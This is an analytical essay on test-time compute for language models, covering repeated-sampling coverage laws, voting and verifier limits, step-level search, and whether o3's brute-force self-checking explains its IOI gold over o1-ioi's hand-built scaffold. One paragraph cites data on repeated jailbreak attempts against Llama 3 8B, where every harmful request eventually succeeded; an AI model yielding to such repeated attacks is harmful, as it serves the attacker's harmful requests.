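*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), published shortly before OpenAI announced o1, measured coverage with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. It tested no reasoning models. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of the CodeContests programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time.

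Several attempts from a cheap model can also solve more problems for less money than one attempt from an expensive model. With the same scaffold, five attempts per issue from the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue from Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. But smaller models aren't better on every task. For the same number of operations, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter version on three mathematics benchmarks, but the larger model was almost always better on CodeContests. The Pythia models, which had probably seen less code in training, solved nothing on CodeContests in 10,000 attempts. They might still be able to solve some problems, since a model with a 0.03% chance of success per attempt would fail 10,000 times in a row about one time in twenty.

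For most models and tasks, Brown and colleagues could fit coverage c with a curve in which −log(c) falls as a power of k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, point out that this is puzzling, because on any single problem −log(c) is close to (1 − p)^k for large k. That expression falls exponentially, much faster than a power law, and their data on individual problems confirm the exponential fall.

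This is because problems differ in difficulty. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a benchmark, the average chance of failing all k attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^k over that range, which is 1/(k + 1). That average falls to 10% after 9 attempts and to 1% after 99. By comparison, a problem with p = 50% has only a 0.2% chance of remaining unsolved after 9 attempts. Easy problems are solved early, so the ones still unsolved after k attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/k.

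How fast the average failure rate falls therefore depends on how many very hard problems the benchmark contains. If the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the share of problems with p below 1/k is proportional to k^(−b), and for large k so is the average failure rate. With b = 0.3, each tenfold increase in attempts halves the failure rate, so coverage might rise from 80% to 90% and then to 95%. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a density of this shape produces the power law and, under mild conditions, is the only kind that does.

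One exception to the power law supports their account. In data on jailbreaking, where an attacker tries repeatedly to make a model comply with a harmful request, success against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Every request eventually succeeded against that model, so there was no tail of very hard ones. Schaeffer and colleagues also forecast the rest of the curve by estimating the distribution of p from a limited number of attempts. On synthetic data, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of fitting the curve directly. The forecast still depends on an assumption about problems too hard to have been solved in the sample. If the model can't solve some of them at all, coverage levels off below 100%.

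### Choosing one answer

A scaffold that must submit a single answer has to choose one from its samples, and majority voting chooses the most frequent. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 30% of its samples, one particular wrong answer in 40%, and many different answers in the other 30%. Ten samples include the right answer 97% of the time. A single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote over 100 samples is right only about 11% of the time, because the wrong answer leads by 10 votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 8. With 1,000 samples, the vote is right less than once in 10,000 tries.

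Adding votes makes a majority vote more certain to return the model's most frequent answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. As the number of votes grows, accuracy on a benchmark therefore approaches the share of problems on which the most frequent answer is right. Attempts that turn up a rare correct answer raise coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, but don't change the outcome of the vote.

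Best-of-n selection can rescue a rare answer, because a scoring model rates every attempt and the scaffold submits the one with the highest rating. Its limit is easiest to see with a verifier that simply accepts or rejects. If it accepts right attempts with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, an accepted attempt is right with probability

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a verifier accepts every right attempt and 5% of wrong ones. On a problem with p = 50%, 95% of accepted attempts are right. On a problem with p = 1%, only 17% are. Sampling 10,000 attempts instead of 100 doesn't change that share, because the number of accepted wrong attempts grows in proportion to the number of right ones. To reach 91% on the harder problem, the verifier would have to accept no more than one in a thousand wrong attempts. A verifier's mistakes therefore matter most when p is small, which is also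 when repeated sampling is most useful.

Brown and colleagues found this limit on MATH, a set of competition problems. As the number of attempts increased from 100 to 10,000, coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried choosing answers by voting, best-of-n with a scoring model, and a vote weighted by the scores. Accuracy with these methods improved at most from 40.5% to 41.4%.

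Some of this gap may come from lucky guesses, since coverage on such problems only requires the final answer to match. Brown and colleagues hand-graded 105 solutions with correct final answers to grade-school problems and found valid reasoning in 96, so guessing was uncommon there. Guessing becomes a bigger concern as k grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 10,000 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. The same concern applies when researchers use pass@k at large k to judge what training adds to a base model.

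Reasoning models have a smaller gap, but it has not closed. In their August 2026 study, which released 1.4 million attempts, Hariri and colleagues sampled 80 answers from each of 20 model configurations on 120 contest problems. Median coverage rose from 56.5% with one attempt to 82.1% with 80. The configuration with the best single-attempt accuracy, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, gave these results:

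| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 75.6% |
| Most frequent of 80 answers | 78.3% |
| Highest total log-probability among 80 | 77.5% |
| Highest average log-probability per token among 80 | 65.8% |
| Perfect choice among 80 (coverage) | 91.7% |

Voting solved about three more problems out of 120 but took 80 times as much generation. On 16 problems, the right answer was in the pool but lost the vote. Picking by average log-probability did worse than a single attempt. The same rule had improved on a single attempt for Codex in 2021, so whether a score helps can depend on the model.

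A stronger scorer does better. On 186 newer contest problems, Hariri and colleagues had Qwen3.6, a later model, rate each attempt for its understanding of the problem, the validity of its reasoning and the support for its conclusion, without seeing the right answer. With 80 attempts by Qwen3.6 itself, this selected a correct answer on 86.6% of problems, while coverage was 94.6%. With attempts by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, selection fell 12 to 16 points short of coverage, depending on the effort setting. Qwen3.6 was worse at telling right from wrong among its own attempts. It rated a random correct attempt above a random incorrect one 74% of the time for its own attempts and 88% of the time for those of gpt-oss. Models may tend to overlook their own kinds of mistakes, or Qwen3.6's mistakes may just have been subtler.

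The study also shows that coverage can be misleading on multiple-choice tests. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions with about ten options each, gpt-oss-20b at high effort had an accuracy of 45% on a single attempt, far better than guessing. With 80 attempts, however, its coverage was 81.9%, while random guessing would have reached more than 99.9%. The model scored lower because it kept repeating the same wrong choices.

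### Why programs and formal proofs are favourable cases

A proof checker for a formal language such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. The false acceptance rate f is therefore practically zero and no longer caps selection. One correct proof among 10,000 attempts is enough, as long as the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

A scaffold can run each candidate program on test inputs and discard those that fail. A wrong program can still pass if the tests don't cover its mistake, and faulty tests can reject a correct one. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same program. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems they checked had tests that rejected solutions listed in the dataset as correct. Some of those tests accepted only one output where the problem allowed several.

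Real programming contests hide the tests and limit submissions, so engineers gave systems such as DeepMind's AlphaCode and OpenAI's o1-ioi their own procedures for choosing which programs to submit.

### Search with a step-level scoring model

Search over partial solutions usually relies on scores from a process reward model, which rates the solution after each step.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tested this kind of search on MATH with a version of Google's PaLM 2. They first trained the scorer on a public dataset of human judgements of individual steps, but even best-of-n selection readily picked bad solutions that the scorer had wrongly rated highly. They then had the model continue many times from each step of a solution, and trained the scorer to predict the share of continuations that reached the correct answer.

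Their beam search has two settings, the number of candidates N and the branching factor M. With N = 16 and M = 4 it works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 possible first steps.
2. The scorer rates each of them.
3. The program keeps the best 4 (N/M) and drops the other 12.
4. The model writes 4 different next steps for each survivor, which makes 16 partial solutions again.
5. The program repeats the scoring, dropping and extending until the solutions are complete or it has done 40 rounds.

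The program then adds up the final scores of all solutions that share an answer and submits the answer with the highest total.

In lookahead search, the model continues from each step for up to k more steps at temperature 0, and the scorer rates the step by where that continuation ends. This should make the ratings more accurate, but it multiplies the compute by k + 1.

Monte Carlo tree search doesn't advance all its candidates together. It repeatedly walks down the tree from the root, extends the branch it reaches, evaluates the new partial solution, and updates the averages of every branch along the way. On the way down, a common version picks the branch with the highest value of

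Q + c √(ln n / nₐ)

where Q is the branch's average score so far, n is the number of visits to the point where the branches divide, nₐ is the number of visits to this branch, and c sets how much the search explores. With c = 0.5 and n = 100, a branch with an average of 0.6 after 80 visits gets 0.72, and one with an average of 0.5 after only 4 visits gets 1.04. The search therefore tries the neglected branch next. Snell and colleagues did not run this method, but regard their lookahead search as a version of it without the exploration.

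To see when search helps, they sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. With small budgets, beam search clearly beat best-of-n. As the budget grew towards 256 solutions, its advantage shrank, and it often did worse than best-of-n. Lookahead search generally did worst for the same compute.

These averages combine very different results across difficulty levels. On the two easiest levels, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew. On the third and fourth, it consistently beat best-of-n. On the hardest, no method made much progress. Snell and colleagues suspect that heavy search finds solutions that the scorer mistakenly rates highly. Some of the selected solutions ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long. On easy problems the scorer is mostly right, so more search mainly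 amplifies its mistakes. On harder ones the model rarely finds the answer unaided, so the scorer's guidance does more good than harm.

The scorer's mistakes also affect pruning. Hariri and colleagues note that pruning is safe only with a check that never rejects a partial solution that could still lead to a correct one. A proof checker that finds an invalid step in a formal proof can provide such a check, but a low rating from a trained scorer can't.

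Snell and colleagues chose the best method for each difficulty level and nearly matched best-of-n with a quarter of the compute, for example with 16 solutions instead of 64. This comparison excludes the compute used to estimate each problem's difficulty. The estimate took 2,048 attempts per problem, far more than the search itself, so a practical system would need to estimate difficulty with much less compute.

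They also asked whether a small model with extra test-time compute could match one about 14 times larger. Training costs about six operations per parameter per token, and generating text costs about two. A model M times larger costs M times as much for both. For the same total, the small model can therefore multiply its test-time compute by

M + 3(M − 1)/R

where R is the number of tokens generated over the model's lifetime divided by the number it was trained on. With M = 14, this is about 258 times when R is 0.16, 63 times when R is 0.79, and 16 times when R is 22. A company that uses its model heavily has already spent most of the saving from the small model on ordinary use, so little is left for extra attempts on each question.

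The small model generally did better on easy and medium questions or under light use, and the larger model did better on hard questions or under heavy use. The comparison favours the small model in one respect, because the larger one answered each question only once, with no extra test-time compute.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) extends these experiments to more models and scorers. It confirms that the best method depends on the difficulty of the problem, and finds that it also depends on which model writes the solutions and which one scores them. It reports that a 7-billion-parameter model with a well-chosen method beat o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on both MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Both benchmarks contain math problems with short answers, and AIME 2024 has only 30 of them. Because the result depends on pairing the right scorer with the right model, it may not carry over to tasks that lack a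 good scorer.

### Parallel and sequential spending at equal cost

Snell and colleagues fine-tuned a model to revise its own answers, then compared N independent attempts with a chain of N revisions. The chain did slightly better. With 128 answers per question, the model did best on easy questions when all the answers were in one chain, and on harder questions when they were split among several chains of moderate length. This makes sense if a first answer to an easy question usually needs only a small correction, while a hard question may need a different approach.

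Later revisions also turned about 38% of correct answers back into wrong ones, so the scaffold had to choose the best answer from the whole chain instead of taking the last one. If each round of revision makes 38% of right answers wrong, it must also correct at least 38% of wrong ones for the last answer to be right at least half the time.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkovScale*, give a formula for any number of rounds of revision. With a and b again the chances that a round corrects a wrong answer and spoils a right one, accuracy after i rounds is

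L + (1 − a − b)^i (p₀ − L), where L = a/(a + b)

and p₀ is the accuracy of the first answer. Their system estimates all three probabilities for each question and skips revision where p₀ is already too high for it to help. Wang and colleagues report that it outperforms earlier parallel and sequential methods on five benchmarks.

With a = 10% and b = 5%, as before, a model that starts at 40% accuracy reaches 53% after four rounds of revision and 61% after ten. Ten independent attempts at 40% accuracy include at least one correct answer 99% of the time, so sampling independently is far better here if a reliable verifier can pick out the correct answer. Without a verifier, voting does better than revision with enough attempts if the right answer is the most frequent, but revision has the advantage if a wrong answer is more common.

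The comparison changes when longer reasoning makes each attempt more accurate. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, two independent attempts with a perfect verifier succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)², which is nearly 2p when p is small. Doubling the length of a single attempt is better if it raises the chance of success above that. This can happen while accuracy is still rising steeply with length, but once accuracy levels off, a second attempt is a better use of the tokens. When Zhou and colleagues doubled the budget of R1-32B from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, accuracy rose by only about one percentage point. A second attempt would have gained more if it had solved just one more of the 60 problems and a verifier had recognised the correct answer. But if a problem needs a thousand dependent steps, attempts that stop after a hundred have almost no chance of solving it, and sampling more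 of them helps little.

The same number of tokens can also take different amounts of computation and time. Each new token has to attend to everything before it, so tokens late in a long chain take more computation. By the formula Brown and colleagues use, a model with the dimensions of Llama-3-8B needs about 2.6 times as many operations for one chain of 100,000 tokens as for 100 chains of 1,000. The model can also generate the short chains at the same time, but it has to generate the tokens of a long chain one after another. A method that needs fewer operations can therefore still take longer. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025) criticises existing work for optimising the amount of computation rather than the performance of the whole system.

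Results for gpt-oss-20b give a rough idea of how much length matters for current reasoning models. On the 186 newer contest problems, 80 low-effort attempts per problem included a correct answer to 135. From 80 high-effort attempts, an imperfect scorer selected a correct answer to 152, so even a perfect verifier choosing among the 80 short attempts would have solved fewer problems. However, the high-effort attempts used more tokens. About 16% of them reached the limit of 81,920 tokens and none of the low-effort ones did, so the same number of tokens would have allowed many more than 80 short attempts.

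## Did o3 learn the checking that engineers had built by hand for o1-ioi?

In 2024, OpenAI entered a version of o1, called o1-ioi, in the IOI. Its engineers built a scaffold that sampled thousands of programs from the model, compared their behaviour and picked 50 to submit for each problem. The system finished near the middle of the field. OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems with a much simpler scaffold, and o3 scored high enough for a gold medal.

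In its paper on contest programming, OpenAI attributes o3's performance to strategies the model learned through reinforcement learning. The main example is o3 checking a fast program against a slow, simple one. The scores show that o3 didn't need most of o1-ioi's scaffold, but they don't establish that this check was the reason. o3 differed from o1-ioi in several other ways, and OpenAI didn't measure what the check contributed.

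### Sampling and filtering in AlphaCode

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) introduced DeepMind's AlphaCode, which set the pattern for scaffolds of this kind. AlphaCode generated up to millions of programs per problem but could submit only ten. To keep the programs varied, it wrote half in Python and half in C++, and put a random difficulty rating and random topic tags into each prompt.

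The scaffold ran every program on the example tests in the problem statement and discarded those that failed. This removed about 99% of the programs but could still leave tens of thousands, many of which were the same solution written differently. To find these duplicates, the scaffold ran the remaining programs on new inputs from a second model, which DeepMind had trained to write test inputs. It clustered programs that gave the same outputs and submitted one from each cluster, starting with the largest.

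The scaffold had no correct outputs for the new inputs, so it relied on agreement among the programs, because correct programs all behave alike while wrong ones can fail in many ways. This is a majority vote over behaviour, so the largest cluster will be wrong if most programs are based on the same misreading of the problem. Ten submissions make this less serious, because the correct cluster only has to be among the ten largest. Over ten Codeforces contests, AlphaCode's estimated rank was in the top 54.3% on average.

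AlphaCode 2 used the same approach with a stronger model, Gemini Pro. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023), the system generated up to a million programs per problem, and filtering left about 50,000 on average. The scaffold grouped these into clusters and kept the ten largest. A second Gemini model, fine-tuned to estimate whether a program is correct, then chose the best program from each cluster. AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 recent problems, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode, and did better than an estimated 85% of contestants.

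AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 samples per problem to match the original AlphaCode with a million. Nine months before OpenAI announced o1, a better model and better fine-tuning data had made almost all of the sampling unnecessary. A later system that needs fewer samples and less selection than its predecessor may therefore just be better at writing programs, without having learned to check them.

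### How o1-ioi chose its submissions

To make o1-ioi, OpenAI continued o1's reinforcement learning with an emphasis on hard programming problems. Its engineers then wrote a selection procedure around the IOI's subtasks, which earn points separately. The procedure worked as follows:

1. For every subtask, the engineers made a copy of the problem statement without the information about the other subtasks.
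2. The model wrote 10,000 candidate programs for the subtask.
3. The model also wrote programs that generate random test inputs, and validators that check whether an input obeys the subtask's limits. For each subtask, the scaffold collected 200 inputs that at least 75% of the validators accepted.
4. The scaffold ran the candidates on these inputs and put those with identical outputs on all of them into one cluster.
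5. It scored each candidate with a learned scoring function and penalties for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the public tests. A cluster's score was the average of its members' scores, minus a penalty for every program already submitted from it. The engineers tuned the weights by random search, simulating submissions on problems from earlier years.
6. The scaffold submitted up to 50 programs per problem. It went round the subtasks in turn, starting with the hardest, and each time took the best program from the best cluster.
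7. When a program earned full marks on a subtask, the scaffold stopped submitting for it. On any larger subtask that contained the solved one, it discarded candidates whose outputs disagreed with the solution on the solved subtask's inputs.

OpenAI reports 10,000 candidate programs per subtask when it describes o1-ioi's method, but 10,000 per problem when it describes the live contest. A problem with six subtasks would have 60,000 candidates by the first count and 10,000 by the second. The test-time compute behind o1-ioi's score is therefore uncertain by a large factor.

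OpenAI also measured the system on Codeforces, adding one component at a time and allowing ten submissions per problem:

| System | Rating | Change |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 | |
| o1-ioi's model, after further reinforcement learning on programming | 1,807 | +134 |
| The same model, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 | +285 |
| The same model with the full selection strategy | 2,214 | +122 |
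| o3 | 2,724 | +510 |

Codeforces ratings resemble the Elo ratings used in chess. A contestant with rating A finishes above one with rating B with a probability of about

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A lead of 122 points therefore means finishing ahead about 67% of the time, and a lead of 510 points about 95% of the time.

About three quarters of the gain from o1 to the full o1-ioi system came from the scaffold, mostly from its simplest rule, which discards programs that fail the public tests. The scaffold's clustering and tuned penalties took far more engineering and added less. A model that can run code could learn to apply the public-test rule to its own programs.

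### What the IOI scores reveal about selection

At the IOI, o1-ioi had ten hours for six problems, like the human contestants. It scored 213 points out of 600, in the 49th percentile. OpenAI estimates that submitting 50 of the candidate solutions at random would have scored 156 on average, so the selection strategy added 57 points. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem and dropped the selection strategy, the model scored 362.14, just above the gold threshold of about 360.

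The strategy thus gained only 57 of the 206 points between choosing programs at random and submitting all of them. The model had written programs that would have earned the other 149, but the scaffold did not pick them.

An appendix to OpenAI's paper prints ten of o1-ioi's programs, one or two per problem, with their scores. The problem totals given there add up to 367.14, but the total for a problem called Mosaic counts the first subtask twice because both programs solve it. If that subtask is worth five points, the corrected sum is 362.14. A perfect selector would then have won gold with ten submissions, out of the 300 that the rules allowed.

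Tossaporn Saengja, who won a bronze medal at the 2013 IOI and has coached students for it, draws a similar conclusion in *o1-ioi and o3 in competitive programming*. He writes that the result with 10,000 submissions means the model "knows" a solution deep in its weights, and that o3 shows reinforcement learning can bring it to the surface. On this view, further training mostly made rare successes common. He also suspects that supervised fine-tuning could do the same more easily, though he offers no experiment to support this.

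### How o3 won gold with a simpler scaffold

OpenAI ran o3 on the six problems after the contest. It gave the model the original statement of each problem, without separate prompts for subtasks, and drew 1,024 samples. It then submitted the 50 samples that had used the most test-time compute. There was no clustering, and no engineer had tuned penalties on earlier contests. The results compare as follows:

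| System and submission rule | IOI 2024 score |
|---|---|
| o1-ioi, 50 random submissions per problem | 156 |
| o1-ioi, 50 submissions chosen by the full strategy | 213 |
| o1-ioi, 10,000 submissions per problem | 362.14 |
| o3, the 50 samples with the most test-time compute | 395.64 |

The last two rows limit what better selection can explain. Submitting all of o1-ioi's 10,000 candidates scored 362.14, so no method of choosing 50 of them could have scored more. o3 scored 33.5 points higher, so it must have solved subtasks that every candidate in o1-ioi's pool had failed. Saengja's idea that hidden solutions come to the surface can't account for those points unless a larger pool would have contained them.

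The o3 model drew about a tenth as many samples per problem as o1-ioi, or fewer if o1-ioi drew 10,000 per subtask. It is less clear how much computation this saved, because each o3 sample may have used a much longer chain of thought and OpenAI doesn't give the number of tokens for either system.

### Checking a fast program against a slow one

OpenAI reports that o3 runs its programs on the public tests and revises them based on the results. When it is hard to tell whether a program is right, o3 often also writes a brute-force solution and compares its outputs with those of the efficient program.

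Suppose a problem asks for the largest sum of any run of one or more neighbouring numbers in a list of integers. A fast program can solve this in a single pass. It adds each number to a running total, resets the total to 0 whenever it becomes negative, and remembers the largest total so far. On [2, −1, 3], the totals are 2, 1 and 4, and the program correctly returns 4.

Now suppose the program starts with 0 as the largest total so far. On [−3, −1, −2], the running total becomes negative at every step and goes back to 0, so the program returns 0. The right answer is −1, the total of the run that contains only the middle number. If every public test includes a positive number, the program still passes them all.

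A slow program can add up every possible run and return the largest sum. The list [−3, −1, −2] has six runs, with sums of −3, −1, −2, −4, −3 and −6, so this program returns −1, and the disagreement exposes the bug. The slow program only has to be right on small inputs. It would be useless as a submission, because a list of 200,000 numbers has about 20 billion runs, far too many for a typical time limit.

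A program can generate inputs at random, so nobody has to guess which ones will expose a bug. If a random small input triggers a bug 5% of the time, the chance that 100 of them all miss it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

The size of the inputs also matters. The bug in the example appears only when every number is negative. If each number is drawn at random, with equal probability, from the whole numbers from −5 to 5, about 9% of three-number lists trigger the bug and about 0.04% of ten-number lists do. A test using a hundred ten-number lists would miss it about 96% of the time.

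The comparison doesn't catch every error. If the model misreads the problem as allowing an empty run, both programs return 0 and agree. The comparison also misses mistakes that occur only on large inputs, such as a number growing too big for the memory reserved for it, and checking whether the fast program is fast enough takes a separate test. If a problem allows several correct outputs, the programs can differ even when both are right.

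### People had already built this check into a scaffold

Human contestants have long used this method, which they call stress testing. *ALGO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) automated it more than a year before OpenAI announced o3. Its scaffold prompts one model to write an exhaustive solution, however slow, and a program that generates random inputs. It limits each input variable to a length of 10 so that the slow solution can finish. It then compares the slow solution's outputs with those of a candidate program from any code-writing model, and can return the failed cases to that model for another attempt.

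The idea works because slow solutions are much easier to write. Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT for both brute-force and efficient solutions, and counted a correct program as a success even if it was too slow. On CodeContests, 72.0% of the brute-force solutions were correct, compared with 7.9% of the attempts at efficient ones. On recent problems from the programming practice site LeetCode, the figures were 88.5% and 41.2%. On HumanEval, where the problem statement more or less describes the procedure, the two prompts did about equally well.

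With this check, Codex's success rate with one submission on CodeContests was eight times as high as when the scaffold picked one of the same programs at random. It was 2.6 times as high as with CodeT, which ranks programs by their agreement with tests that the model itself writes. The slow programs were less reliable for checking other programs than for solving the problems, since their verdicts matched the official ones only 75% of the time.

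A model doesn't need o3's training to write the slow, brute-force program used to check a faster one. In an example from *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't directly solve a problem about matching two rows of cards, but it wrote a brute-force program that worked for rows of up to ten cards. Engineers still ask for such programs explicitly. The prompts in *Solvita* (2026), a more recent scaffold, include an instruction to prefer an exact solver for small inputs over a "brittle formula".

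But Claude and ChatGPT wrote these programs on request. If o3 wrote one without being asked, because the problem called for it, then it had learned when to write such programs as well as how.

### Two checks that share some parts

The check that OpenAI reports in o3 differs from the one its engineers built for o1-ioi, though both generate inputs and compare outputs. After the model had finished, o1-ioi's scaffold compared thousands of candidate programs with one another and used agreement to choose among them. While still working on a problem, o3 compares one candidate with a reference program and can repair the candidate if their outputs disagree.

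This difference affects which mistakes each method can catch. Suppose that 60% of the candidates for the run problem start the largest total at 0. They agree on every input, so clustering puts them in the largest cluster. A single correct brute-force program would reveal the mistake in all of them. The learned scoring function might also catch it, but the clustering would favour these programs.

The nearest equivalent in o1-ioi is its last step. Once the scaffold had solved a subtask with small limits, it used the accepted program's outputs on that subtask to reject candidates for a larger one. If the accepted program was slow, this amounted to a brute-force check, with the advantage that the grading system had already confirmed its answers. But the check could begin only after a submission had earned full marks on the smaller subtask, whereas o3 could check a program without submitting anything.

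The strategy in OpenAI's example is thus closer to ALGO's than to o1-ioi's. It could still have made much of o1-ioi's selection unnecessary, because if most of a model's attempts end in a correct program, even a poor selector will usually pick a correct one.

### What else changed between the two systems

o3's better result can't be attributed to the check alone, because the comparison doesn't hold everything else fixed, most obviously the amount of training. When it released o3 in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported an "additional order of magnitude" in both training compute and inference-time reasoning. The research organisation Epoch AI takes the tenfold increase in training compute to refer to the reinforcement learning phase alone, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the absolute amount, as Epoch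 AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* acknowledges. The contest paper used early checkpoints of o3, so the tenfold figure may not apply to them exactly.

More reinforcement learning could, for example, improve the model's knowledge of algorithms, its handling of edge cases and its tendency to try another approach when one fails. Any of these improvements would raise the score even if o3 never wrote a brute-force program.

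The training data also differed, because OpenAI used a later checkpoint of o3 for the IOI than for Codeforces, trained on more recent data. OpenAI says that the contest took place after this checkpoint's training cut-off and that a search found none of the six problems in the training set. That makes memorised answers unlikely, but newer data can also contain more solved problems and explanations of how to solve them.

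The base model may have changed as well. A forum post from December 2024, *o3*, quotes OpenAI as attributing o3 to further scaling of reinforcement learning, but leaves open whether the base model is new. *What is o3's base model?* argues that it is probably GPT-4o, because o3-mini has the same knowledge cut-off as GPT-4o and o1. This evidence is indirect, since o3-mini is a different model from o3. If the base model did change, that could explain some of the improvement, as it did when Gemini Pro replaced AlphaCode's original model.

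### People still sampled and selected

OpenAI's engineers removed most of the scaffold for o3. They still chose to draw 1,024 samples per problem and submit the 50 that used the most test-time compute. That selection rule is hand-designed, though it is very simple and uses no knowledge of the IOI.

It is unknown how submitting the longest attempts affected o3's score. Muennighoff and colleagues found that longer attempts by their s1 model were less accurate than shorter ones, so choosing the longest doesn't necessarily help. It may have helped o3, perhaps because its longest attempts contained the most testing and revision. OpenAI could have shown this by reporting the average score of 50 random samples from o3, but it reported that figure only for o1-ioi.

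The Codeforces rating of 2,724 depends on more selection than the IOI score does. In a passage on how long o3 takes to answer, an appendix mentions that o3 "uses a learned scoring function for test-time ranking". OpenAI drew 1,162 programs for each problem, ranked them and submitted up to ten. The same appendix lists the number of correct programs among the 1,162 for each problem, and the chance that ten unranked ones would include a correct program. Adding up these figures over the 102 problems from the 12 contests shows what the ranking was worth:

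| Programs submitted per problem | Problems solved, out of 102 |
|---|---|
| One at random | about 46 on average |
| Ten at random | about 62 on average |
| Up to ten, in ranked order | 73 |
| All 1,162 | 79 |

Ranking the programs solved about 11 more problems than ten random submissions would have, and it could have added at most 17. On one problem, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct. Ten random picks would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, but the ranking put one first. On another problem, 12 programs were correct, and the first of them came after eight failed submissions.

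Whatever checking o3 did within its attempts, many of its programs were still wrong, and a separate step had to select among them. o1-ioi's scaffold also included a learned scoring function, so o1-ioi's rating of 2,214 and o3's of 2,724 both come from systems that sampled heavily and selected with a trained scorer. OpenAI doesn't report o3's rating without the ranking. The ranking could have raised it considerably, since contests award more points for harder problems, where correct programs are rare. According to OpenAI, choosing among 1,000 samples with a learned scoring function raised o1's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 74% to 93%.

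### One example and no ablation

OpenAI shows one chain of thought in which o3 writes a brute-force solution and compares it with a faster one. It says that o3 often does this on problems that are hard to verify, but doesn't report how often o3, o1 or o1-ioi did so. The example therefore can't show that o3's additional training made it check its work this way more often.

The less often o3 uses the check, the less the check can raise its overall success rate. Suppose the check raises the success rate of the attempts that use it from 30% to 40%. The overall success rate then rises by half a percentage point if o3 uses the check in 5% of attempts, and by eight points if it does so in 80%. A single example is compatible with either frequency.

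Counting how often attempts with a brute-force check succeed wouldn't be enough to show whether the check helps. If o3 writes brute-force programs mainly for difficult problems, attempts that include one will fail more often than the rest even if the check helps. The check will look more useful than it is if o3 writes them mainly for problems it was already likely to solve.

An ablation, which removes one component and measures the change, would avoid this difficulty. OpenAI could let o3 run its efficient program on the public tests but stop it from comparing outputs with a second program, and measure how far the score falls on the same problems. It could also apply o1-ioi's full selection strategy to o3's samples, which should add little if o3's own checking has replaced what that strategy did. OpenAI does not report results for either experiment.

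Before o3's additional training, OpenAI had already trained o1 to write and run code, so o1 could check whether a program compiled and passed the tests it was given, and revise it within a single attempt. OpenAI also says the additional training for o1-ioi improved the model's runtime checks. From there, writing a second program to use as a reference is a fairly small step. Reinforcement learning may well have encouraged it, since attempts that catch a bug before the final answer are rewarded more often.

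### What OpenAI can fairly claim

OpenAI's main conclusion is that scaling up general-purpose reinforcement learning works better than building specialised procedures for one contest. Much of this conclusion holds despite the objections. At the IOI, o3 outscored o1-ioi by 182.64 points under the same limit of 50 submissions, without subtask prompts, generated test inputs or clustering. Its submissions were the 50 samples that used the most compute, but that is a general selection rule and is unlikely to account for most of the lead.

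OpenAI could also reply that the confounds don't matter much for this practical conclusion. A developer deciding where to spend effort may not care whether o3 improved through brute-force checks or better knowledge of algorithms, as long as more training produced both. This reply is fair if the improvement came from reinforcement learning, but weaker if a new base model or more recent data contributed much of it. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough to rule that out.

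Hand-designed selection can still help a lot when a model rarely writes correct programs, even though o3 didn't need it. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), an open-weight model used a scaffold that clusters and ranks its programs. It scored 332.27 at the IOI with 50 programs per subtask and 446.75 with 5,000, keeping to the limit of 50 submissions in both cases.

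There is less support for OpenAI's more specific explanation, that techniques which emerged in training, such as brute-force checking, more than made up for the missing selection pipeline. o3 did outperform o1-ioi without the pipeline, but OpenAI's evidence doesn't show which of o3's abilities were responsible.

Of the three possible meanings of "emergent", the paper supports the scaffold claim, which is that o3's scaffold contained no instruction to write a slow program and compare outputs. We have only OpenAI's word for this, because the company has published neither the full prompts nor the reward it used in training. OpenAI also says it used reinforcement learning to teach o3 how and when to use tools, so only the particular way o3 used code execution appears to have emerged.

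The paper doesn't rule out that o3 saw examples of the strategy in training. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what examples it used in fine-tuning, and descriptions of stress testing, including ALGO's, were public well before OpenAI announced o3. The base model may have learned the method from such text, and reinforcement learning may then have made the model use it more often. Only OpenAI can sample o3's base model to check whether it ever used the method by itself, and its paper reports no such test.

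## Have the strongest contest systems since then dropped hand-designed search?

OpenAI's later contest systems dropped the generated tests and hand-tuned scoring used in o1-ioi, but people still designed the process, in which models wrote candidate programs and a model chose among them. NVIDIA still writes the whole search procedure by hand, and in August 2026 one of its systems outscored every human contestant on the IOI problems. There is less evidence about OpenAI's systems, because the company has described them mostly in short public statements, while NVIDIA has published its prompts, selection rules and ablations.

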